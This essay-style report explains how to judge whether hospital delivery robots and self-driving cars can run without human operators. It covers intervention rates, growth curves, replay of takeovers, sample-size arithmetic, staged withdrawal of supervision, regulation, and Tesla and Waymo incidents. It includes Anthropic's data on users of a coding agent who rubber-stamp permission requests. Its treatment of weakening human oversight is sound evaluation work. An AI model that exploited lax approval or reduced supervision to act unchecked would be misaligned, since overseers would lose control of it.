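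The same method can test the robots' requests. Engineers can reduce these just by raising the threshold for calling an operator. Yu and colleagues' ARMADA system bases the threshold on how far successful runs stray from the demonstrations. If it were set so that 95 percent of those runs stayed below it, about one successful run in 20 would trigger a false alarm. At 99 percent, about one in 100 would, but the software would also miss more real failures.

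Yu and colleagues adjust the detector's threshold during 30 calibration runs and then freeze it for the test. They report how many failures the detector catches and how many successful runs it doesn't flag. A hospital should ask for both figures. If the new version asks for help half as often but also catches fewer of the planted faults, the drop in requests is a bad sign. Engineers can also run both versions of the detector on month 1's recordings and compare the requests each would have made.

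### Experience with a coding agent

Users of AI agents also change how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent act without asking. They can also interrupt it while it is working.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops or the user interrupts.)

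The agent appears to need less and less help if we count approvals, but more and more if we count interruptions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, though the figures fit other explanations too. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was also a heavy user, and may have preferred less checking from the start. Following the same people over time would help show whether individuals changed their habits or the mix of users changed as some left.

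Manual approval may involve little checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of the agent's permission requests, and that over time some stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An interruption also doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. Of the interruptions, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent were because users already had enough help to continue by themselves. A hospital's log should likewise record why an operator stepped in.

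Anthropic has better evidence of improvement from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Inattention could explain the fall in interventions, but it would not normally raise the success rate. Part of the improvement may have come from staff learning to give clearer instructions. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and a check by people who did not know the session dates would have strengthened the result.

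The study also suggests an easy test for the hospital fleet. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. It did not jump when Anthropic released new models, and Anthropic takes this smooth growth as a sign that better models were not the only cause. The hospital company could plot its intervention rate against the dates of its software updates. If the rate keeps falling between updates, while the policy is fixed, something other than the updates must be causing the decline. Sudden drops at each update would point to the software, unless the company changed its counting rule or its request threshold on the same days.

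### What a reliability growth curve can predict

Engineers have long used reliability growth curves to track machines that they repair as faults appear. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains the idea behind the software versions. Each fault causes failures at random, developers try to fix a fault once it has caused one, and testing continues until the next failure reveals another. A common form of the curve is:

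N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures up to time t, λ sets the scale and β sets the shape. If β is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate, and if it is between 0 and 1 they become rarer. The rate at time t, in the notation of JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a guide to statistical software, is:

λβt^(β−1)

The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* allows time to be measured in missions instead of hours, so for the hospital fleet t can be the number of deliveries and N the number of interventions.

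The fleet had 200 interventions after 1,000 deliveries and 641 after 15,000. The value of β follows from these two points:

β = ln(641 ÷ 200) ÷ ln(15,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.43

This makes λ about 10.3. The curve then gives 561 interventions after 11,000 deliveries, which matches the fleet's total at the end of month 5. Each doubling of deliveries cuts the intervention rate by about a third, because 2^(−0.57) is about 0.67. By the end of month 6, the rate is about 18 interventions per 1,000 deliveries.

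Progress on such a curve keeps slowing. At 4,000 deliveries a month, the fleet would need more than 50 years, or about 2.5 million deliveries, to reach one intervention per 1,000 deliveries. A manager who drew a straight line through the first six months would expect to reach that rate far sooner.

*Power law (Duane) model*, from the statistics handbook of the American standards agency NIST, gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 for growth (1 − β) in industrial improvement programmes. The fleet's 0.57 is near the fast end.

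Its worked example shows how uncertain these curves can be. A machine fails ten times in 1,500 hours, or once every 150 hours on average. Failures become rarer during the test, and by the end the curve gives about 310 hours between them, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 158 to 549 hours. The hospital fleet has many more events, so its β is better known, at roughly 0.40 to 0.46 if interventions are independent. Even within that narrow range, the forecast varies from 1.7 million to 3.7 million deliveries.

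A good fit does not show why the rate fell. In the worked example, the fleet's totals match the curve perfectly, although easier work cut the rate by a factor of 3.6 and better software by only 1.4. By month 6, 95 percent of deliveries were easy. If the rest became easy too, the rate would fall by at most another factor of 1.4 at month 1's level of skill, but the forecast requires a factor of about 18. The curve is therefore too optimistic unless the robots improve much faster than before.

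Real data may not establish a trend. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7 percent a month and Pony AI's by about 14 percent, while Zoox's stayed flat. Waymo's appeared to fall by 2 percent a month, but its monthly counts varied more than they would if disengagements occurred independently. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish Waymo's trend from zero.

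Their correction widens the margin of error but doesn't explain the extra variation, which they say may come from changes in fleets and routes. Such changes could also have produced some of the improvement at Cruise and Pony AI, so those companies' records need the same tests as the hospital fleet's.

Zhao and colleagues consider growth curves useful for planning further road tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. A curve predicts the next stretch of driving from the past trend, which the latest update may have broken. If the update made the car more dangerous, the forecast would not change until the failures began. Zhao and colleagues also point out that disengagement counts omit dangerous moments that neither the car nor the driver noticed.

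A more basic limitation for an evaluator who wants to remove the operators is that the curve describes supervised robots. It depends on operators continuing to catch problems at a similar rate and on their corrections continuing to improve the policy. Without operators, there would be no interventions to count and no corrections, and the robots would reach situations that operators used to prevent.

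At 2.5 million deliveries, the curve predicts one intervention per 1,000 supervised deliveries. The failure rate without supervision could be lower if most of the remaining interventions were unnecessary, or higher if operators were missing problems or preventing one mistake from leading to others. The curve also doesn't show how serious the failures would be, such as whether they would delay a delivery or injure a patient.

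## Estimating the risk without the operator

Suppose nobody was hurt in the hospital fleet's 4,000 deliveries in month 6, while an operator was watching the robots. The operator stepped in 80 times, and some of those deliveries might otherwise have ended in an injury. A clean record under supervision is therefore weak evidence about the risk without it.

An evaluator can estimate that risk by replay analysis, which means working out what would have happened each time an operator intervened if the operator had done nothing. This costs little and puts nobody in danger, but it relies on guesses about events that never happened. The evaluator can avoid those guesses by running the robots without operators and counting the harm, but that can take years and exposes people to the risk being measured.

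### How replay analysis works

An early large example came from Waymo. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, replayed a year of the company's test driving around Phoenix, Arizona. A trained driver sat behind the wheel and could take over at any time. After each takeover, the researchers followed roughly these steps:

1. They started a simulated car with the real car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, and fed it the real car's sensor recordings.
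2. They let the driving software control the simulated car for the next few seconds.
3. They compared its path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If the paths never overlapped, they counted no contact.
4. If the paths did overlap, they used a model of human reactions to predict whether the other person would have braked or swerved in time.
5. If the two still touched, they estimated how serious the contact would have been from its speed and angle and from what the car hit.

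In the second step, the researchers used the software version the car was running on the day of the takeover, because newer versions had already been improved using these takeovers.

The fourth step is needed because other people's recorded movements were responses to what the operator did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and maintains speed. In the replay the car slows down and the vehicle behind, which never had to brake in reality, runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

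The method is also weakest at predicting how other people would have reacted. Waymo's models gave one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers differ and a half-second difference can determine whether two cars collide. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a range of responses would be more realistic, and say they chose a single one for simplicity and transparency. Some cases depended on judgement, such as one in which a driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The researchers assumed the driver was drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired and would not have swerved, so the replay ended with a 29 mph crash into the Waymo car, which had already stopped. If they had assumed an alert driver, the replay might have ended without a collision.

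Waymo wrote the driving software, built the reaction models and evaluated the results. That doesn't mean the results are biased, but outsiders can't rerun them because Waymo kept the models private. Some assumptions are easy to check physically. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using a closed course to confirm, for example, that a simulated car brakes as hard as the real one. A closed course can't confirm that a simulated pedestrian reacts the way a startled person would.

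An outside evaluator can at least test the people or software making the predictions. The evaluator takes recordings of tense moments in which nobody intervened, stops each one early, and asks the person or software to predict what happened next. The rest of the recording shows the answer, so the evaluator can count how often the predictions were wrong.

A few seconds of replay are usually enough for a car about to hit something, but not for a hospital robot that asks for help and gets no answer, because the harm may come hours later, when a patient's medicine has not arrived. Reviewers need to know what the robot does when nobody replies and how soon someone on the ward would have noticed the problem.

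Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the same reasoning to a safety monitor, a program that can allow or override a car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, later recordings can show whether that was right. If it overrides, a safe outcome doesn't prove that the override was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad point to Waymo's study as a way to do this. They assume in their statistics that the reconstructions are correct, and they list this as a limitation.

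They also find that when a failure record omits each failure's type, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For a hospital fleet, the two types to distinguish are needless interventions and missed hazards.

### What Waymo's replays added to the record

The study covers 6.1 million miles with test drivers in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars were involved in 20 real contacts, a term that includes a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In the replays, another 27 contacts would have happened if the test driver had not taken over, for a total of 47. Schwall and colleagues classify these as 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts because the replays of two real contacts were worse than the events themselves, and they counted the worse version.

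| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Between crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |
| Serious enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 |

The actual contacts alone would have misrepresented the kind of danger as well as its amount. Most were other drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind, which a test driver can do little to prevent. Test drivers had prevented nearly all the collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, so those collisions appear almost entirely in the replays. None of the 47 contacts would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and nearly all involved an error by another road user.

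The 65,000 driverless miles were too few to check the replays. At the estimated rate of 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one in about 130,000, the expected number over that distance is about half a contact. There was one, a rear-end collision, which is consistent with the estimate but also with a rate several times as high.

In the replay, 27 disengagements led to contact and more than 99.9 percent did not, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, most of them for reasons unrelated to safety. With so many cases that looked harmless, even a small error rate among them would change the total number of contacts a lot. If one disengagement in 1,000 was wrongly classed as harmless, the count of 27 leaves out at least as many contacts as it includes.

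### The hospital fleet's 80 interventions

The hospital company should define harm before anyone looks at the recordings, for instance as an injury or a medicine that arrives too late to be safe. It should then give all 80 interventions from month 6 to reviewers from outside the company. If they find that 4 of the 80 prevented harm, and no harm occurred in the other deliveries, the estimate for unsupervised robots is 4 harmful events in 4,000 deliveries, or 1 per 1,000. With only four events, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 2.6 per 1,000.

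That interval allows for chance but not for reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly cleared just 4 of the other 76 interventions, the true figure would be 2 per 1,000.

The reviewers will also be unsure about many cases. Perhaps only two interventions clearly prevented harm, while in each of eight others there was a one-in-four chance that a visitor would have failed to step aside. The best estimate is still 4, or 1 per 1,000, since 2 + 8 × 0.25 = 4. But a company that counted only the clear cases would report 0.5 per 1,000, and one that counted every possible case would report 2.5. A good report would give all three rates.

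An estimate of 1 per 1,000 is enough to rule out a direct test for now. At 4,000 deliveries a month, unsupervised robots would cause about four harmful events a month, and no hospital should agree to that just to get a better estimate.

### Testing without the operator

Once replay suggests that the risk is low, the company can begin to count harm in unsupervised deliveries. If each delivery independently has the same small probability p of causing harm, the probability of getting through n deliveries without any is:

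(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each delivery has a risk p of causing harm, the chance of n deliveries without harm is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. After n deliveries without harm, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk is therefore about 3/n. If the true risk were higher, a run this long without harm would happen less than one time in 20.

To show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, the fleet would need to complete 300,000 deliveries without harm. Any harmful event during the test would raise that number.

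| Harmful events in the test | Deliveries needed | Time at 4,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 474,000 | 9.9 years |
| 2 | 630,000 | 13.1 years |

The company has to choose a row in advance. If it plans for 300,000 deliveries and extends the test to 474,000 when something goes wrong, it gives itself a second chance to pass. A fleet with a risk of exactly 1 in 100,000 would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

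A fleet also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A fleet with half the permitted risk would complete 300,000 deliveries without harm only 22 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted risk would do so 74 percent of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the robots are too dangerous.

Month 6's clean record was misleading. If we treated its 4,000 deliveries as unsupervised, the same formula would give an upper limit of 0.75 per 1,000, which is lower than the replay estimate of 1 per 1,000.

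If replay showed that none of the 80 interventions had prevented harm, the upper limit on the risk would still be 0.75 per 1,000, or 75 times the target of 1 in 100,000. If someone walks beside the robot with a stop button during the direct test, each press needs its own replay.

### Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate, to show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

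Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20 percent, an evaluator would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe before they go on sale, and that developers would need other methods.

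The 400-year figure depends on an arbitrary fleet size, as Jones (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. He called the figure silly and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. By the same arithmetic, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before selling its cars. Putting 100,000 unproven cars on the road would expose the public to the risk that the test was meant to rule out.

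Another reply, which Kalra and Paddock also discuss, is to count less severe events. American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show that it matched those rates, a fleet would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. Companies now drive much further than that, though even Waymo's 61.5 million miles in California are less than a quarter of the 275 million needed for deaths. Remote agents were also available to advise Waymo's cars, so even a perfect record would reflect the performance of the cars and agents together.

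The hospital company could likewise count bumps. If one bump in 100 causes harm, 3,000 deliveries without a bump would be enough to show that bumps happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries, and therefore that the risk of harm is below 1 in 100,000. But that ratio may not hold once the operators leave. They may have been preventing the hard bumps and ignoring the gentle ones, in which case a larger share of bumps would cause harm without them. Waymo's replays are a reason to worry about this, because the contacts that test drivers prevented were mostly of a different kind from those that still happened.

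The most developed reply is to use evidence from before the test. Jones was answering Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the paper by Zhao and colleagues and defended the original arithmetic but thought it left out too much. Developers know something about a car's safety before they put it on the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to their confidence. It can add very little. Strigini recalled a 1993 paper in which he and Bev Littlewood argued that an airliner's flights before certification add almost nothing to confidence that it meets a target of one accident in a billion hours.

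Zhao and colleagues assume that the developers aim for a risk well below the limit they have to prove, and that an assessor has some confidence that they achieved it. As long as no failure occurs, the worst case this allows can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before it × e^(n(p − ε))

Here p is the limit to prove, ε is the developers' goal and n is the number of miles or deliveries. Confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent means 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds to bring an assessor from 90 to 95 percent. With a goal 100 times lower than the limit, the calculation gives these results.

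| Assessor's confidence before the test | Miles without a death, for cars | Harmless deliveries, for the hospital fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 75,000 |
| 10% | 476 million | 519,000 |
| Not used (the 3/n rule) | 275 million | 300,000 |

An optimistic assessor needs only a quarter of the deliveries that the 3/n rule requires, while a sceptical one needs more than the rule requires. Assessors will therefore argue mostly about where the 90 percent came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a simple safety system that doesn't depend on machine learning, since engineers know how to verify such systems. A hospital robot, for example, might have gearing that keeps it below walking pace and a bumper switch that cuts its motors. These would support the 90 percent much better than the company's general faith in its software.

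Prior confidence doesn't always shorten a test, because a harmful event can quickly erase its benefit. After one death, Zhao and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, even with 90 percent prior confidence. The calculation behind the table of harmful events above would require about 1.15 billion.

### Clustered failures and new software

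All these sums assume that failures are independent and that nothing changes during the test. Neither is quite true of a hospital.

Failures often come in clusters, because the conditions that cause them last for a while. If the robots' true risk were 1 in 50,000, twice the limit, we would expect six harmful events in 300,000 deliveries. If those events were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.2 percent. But if they came in groups of six, for example whenever contractors polished a certain floor, we would expect only one group, and the chance of seeing none would be 37 percent. A hospital that saw none would probably conclude that the robots were safe.

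Salako and Muhammad find a more extreme version of this. When they allow for some doubt about independence, their worst-case confidence in the software rises at first as the run of successes grows, but eventually falls back towards zero, because a very long run without failure can suggest easy conditions more than good software.

Reviewers can address this by collecting deliveries across many wards, seasons and times of day, and by counting groups of related failures as well as individual ones. The same applies to replay. If three of the four harmful cases in month 6 happened at the same glass door on the same afternoon, the reviewers have observed two separate problems rather than four, and the interval should be wider than 0.3 to 2.6.

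Software updates are a bigger obstacle because, strictly speaking, the count restarts with each new version. Salako and Muhammad say their results hold only between significant updates or changes in the environment. If the hospital company updates its policy every month, no version makes more than 4,000 deliveries, which is too few to show a risk below 0.75 per 1,000 from that version's record alone.

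The old version's record still counts as evidence if there is good reason to think the update did not make the robots more dangerous. We can apply the method that gave 19 million extra miles for a car after an update to the fleet. If the old version had made its 75,000 harmless deliveries and the assessor was 99 percent sure that the new version was no more dangerous, the new version would need about 21,000 more harmless deliveries, or five months' work. If the assessor was only 80 percent sure, it would need more than 180,000. A company that wants to prove a very low risk will therefore have to update its robots less often or find a way to show that most updates cannot affect safety.

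### Harm that operators cause

The calculations so far include only the harm that operators prevent. Operators also cause some harm, and a fair estimate of the risk without them has to subtract it.

Tesla's robotaxis provide the clearest examples, because Tesla's remote operators can drive the cars at low speed. American companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. By October 2026, these reports included five crashes of Tesla robotaxis under remote control, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three.

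| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the number of crashes under remote driving was still five in late November, out of 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. It found none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, as we would expect, since their remote staff only give advice.

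Every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert points out, but the reports cover only crashes, so they can't show how well operators drive. Calculating a crash rate would require the total number of takeovers, which Tesla does not disclose. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report their mileage or fleet size either.

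Operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes, or about 12 percent. Tesla describes remote driving as a rare last resort, so its operators almost certainly drove much less than 12 percent of the distance. The cars therefore probably crashed more often per mile with an operator driving than with the software driving. This comparison is rough, and it is unfair to the operators because they take over in awkward places, as in Dallas, where the car was stuck between a concrete mixer and the SUV it then hit.

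Someone could easily blame the software for these crashes by mistake. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five, and in two of them, only the written description mentions the remote operator. Tesla kept those descriptions confidential until May 2026.

Operators who only give advice can also cause harm. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating, and this account comes from its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

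The software had done the right thing until a person gave it the wrong answer, but that doesn't show the car would have been safer alone. Five other vehicles, driven by people as far as the report indicates, passed the same bus. Waymo's cars had also passed school buses before, and in December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A replay could help show whether the car would have waited for the bus to leave or eventually driven on if nobody had answered.

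With both kinds of effect included, the number of harmful events to expect without operators is:

harm that happened − harm operators caused + harm operators prevented

If an operator in month 6 had reversed a robot onto a visitor's foot, the supervised record would show one harmful event, but the estimate without operators would still be 1 − 1 + 4 = 4. Operators would therefore have spared the hospital three harmful events that month. If better software later reduced that estimate from four to one while operators went on causing one harmful event a month, the operators would no longer make the hospital safer, though they might still rescue many deliveries.

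## Withdrawing operators in stages

Even if the estimated risk of running without operators is low, a company can withdraw one kind of help at a time and restore it if the results get worse. Before each step, the evaluator needs evidence about the kind of help being withdrawn, because a robot that no longer needs anyone watching it may still need to call someone for help.

### From constant watching to no fallback

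The table sets out possible stages for the hospital fleet.

| Stage | Protection lost | Evidence to have first | Result that should send the fleet back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator per robot | None yet | Safe runs in a closed area | Any injury, which should stop the trial |
| One operator for several robots | Undivided attention | Operators still catch planted faults about as often | They miss more faults, or calls wait too long |
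| Help only on request | Someone to notice errors the robot does not detect | Replay finds that unrequested interventions almost never prevented harm | A dangerous error without a request |
| Review afterwards | Help during the delivery | Robots stop safely and out of the way when nobody answers | A robot blocks a bed or fire door, or too many medicines arrive late |
| No fallback | Someone to find slow or repeated failures | Months in which reviewers found nothing that automatic alarms had missed | Any serious failure, or a major change to the building or software |

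The riskiest step is often the one where operators stop watching the robots and only answer their requests. Suppose the robots requested 60 of the 80 interventions in month 6, and operators started the other 20 themselves. If three of the four interventions that prevented harm were among those 20, operators who only answered requests would have let three harmful events happen in 4,000 deliveries. The company should then keep people watching, even if the robots handle the other 60 well. If the robots had requested all four, the change would have removed no known protection, though 4,000 deliveries are too few to rule out rare harm that only a watching operator would prevent.

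A car with nobody aboard that can still call a remote agent has reached "help only on request", but it is not unsupervised, because a person stands ready to step in. All seven companies that answered Senator Markey have such people, so none of their driverless miles show how the vehicles would perform without that help. The last two stages suit jobs in which a failure can be left until morning. A hospital might accept them for clean linen long before it accepted them for medicines.

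A company can test each reduction in operator involvement before making it. For example, before limiting operators to helping when the system asks, it can have them keep watching but intervene unasked only to prevent an injury. Each such intervention shows the evaluator a failure that operators would not have stopped at the next stage. Operators let lesser failures continue, so the evaluator can see how they end.

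Different parts of the fleet can change stages at different times. For example, robots could work on request on single-floor routes while an operator still watches every trip that uses a lift. The company has to keep enough trained operators to go back a stage. If it dismisses them all in the week it stops watching, it cannot keep the commitments in the last column of the table.

### Permits for each stage

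California's rules for road vehicles follow a similar sequence. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy its vehicles. According to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and a heavy one 500,000. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

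The mileage adds little support to that argument. At the rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers, a human would average about a tenth of a crash in 50,000 miles, so most companies would finish without one even if their cars crashed several times as often as human drivers. The requirement does make a company gain some experience at each stage before moving to the next. Most of the evidence on safety has to come from the safety case.

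To carry passengers in California, a company needs a second permit, from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The commission runs separate pilot and deployment programmes for cars with and without a driver. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that on 3 December the commission simplified reinstatement after a suspension. If the commission suspended a company only because the DMV had done so, the DMV's reinstatement can now be enough to end the commission's suspension, unless passenger safety is also at issue.

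Chinese authorities have paid more attention to where the safety operator sits. Under Beijing's test rules, the operator moved from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car. An operator in the passenger seat cannot steer but can still press a stop button, so the early moves remove only part of the protection. The transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines allow fully driverless taxis to rely on remote operators if the city government agrees, with at least one operator for every three vehicles. Pony.ai and WeRide have since reported many more vehicles per operator.

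German and British law focus on what the remote person must do. Under a 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", who must be able to switch it off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it constantly. If the vehicle puts itself into a safe stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. A company that only responded to its cars' requests for help might struggle to show that it was detecting problems.

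All four countries' rules assume that a driverless vehicle can contact a person. The rules cover removing people from the car, but none describes how a company would show that it no longer needs people supporting the car from outside.

### Taking permission back

A regulator that can only grant or revoke a permit may hesitate to act on a limited problem. California's new rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, its locations, its speed or the weather it drives in.

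The DMV used this power on Waymo in November 2026, as Potter (2026) describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar driverless cars from freeways. Service on ordinary streets continued, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which in effect put it back a stage on those roads.

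The two incidents mattered because Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It had paused freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the DMV described "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite those corrections. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will consider lifting the restriction.

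A good overall record did not settle the question. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. But an average over all roads barely reflects performance in construction zones, which make up a tiny share of the miles. For the hospital fleet, the equivalent would be to restore monitoring on the route where robots keep making the same mistake and to require a test for that mistake before they return, even after a month without trouble elsewhere.

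### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. On 22 January 2026 Elon Musk announced drives with "no safety monitor in the car". SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* describes riders' videos of other cars following the robotaxis, apparently with monitors inside, which Musk's wording did not rule out. Tesla did not explain what the following cars were for. If their occupants could stop the robotaxi, the company had moved its monitors to another car and was still using at least one person per robotaxi.

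The actual withdrawal took longer. None of the 170 Austin rides tracked over two weeks in August had a monitor aboard, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), citing Tesla's first safety report for the service, reports that by 18 October the cars had driven about 3.1 million miles without a monitor in six cities in Texas and Florida, with more than two thirds of those miles in Austin. On 17 November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas (Teslarati, *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026), though a registered car may not be carrying riders. In California its cars still have a human driver.

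In early December Tesla announced a much larger figure, 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included supervised driving, so the October figure is more useful.

Tesla calls these miles unsupervised, although the cars could still call remote operators. The company reports no injuries and no airbag deployments, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having no injury crashes.

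But much depends on the benchmark, which works out at about 290 injury crashes per 100 million miles. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, we would expect 2.4 in 3.1 million miles and would see none about 9 percent of the time. Tesla has some reason to choose a higher figure, because city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways and many minor crashes go unreported. But the cars' slow speeds make injuries less likely. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) found that the median speed before a reported robotaxi crash was 1 mph and none of the crashes happened on a highway.

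The evidence was much weaker when Tesla first used it to reassure investors. In July the company cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). Even by Tesla's own benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1.1 injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than those drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Nearly nine tenths of the October total came after that announcement, so Tesla expanded the service before gathering most of the evidence for it.

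The October total also covers some conditions much better than others. About 862,000 of the miles were at night, but only 113,000, fewer than 4 in 100, were in rain. A staged withdrawal could have kept monitors aboard in rain. The total leaves out miles with a monitor aboard, so it can't show whether the cars crashed more or less often after the monitors left.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. Waymo adopted this check out of caution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some stood in intersections with their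 hazard lights on while they waited for a response.

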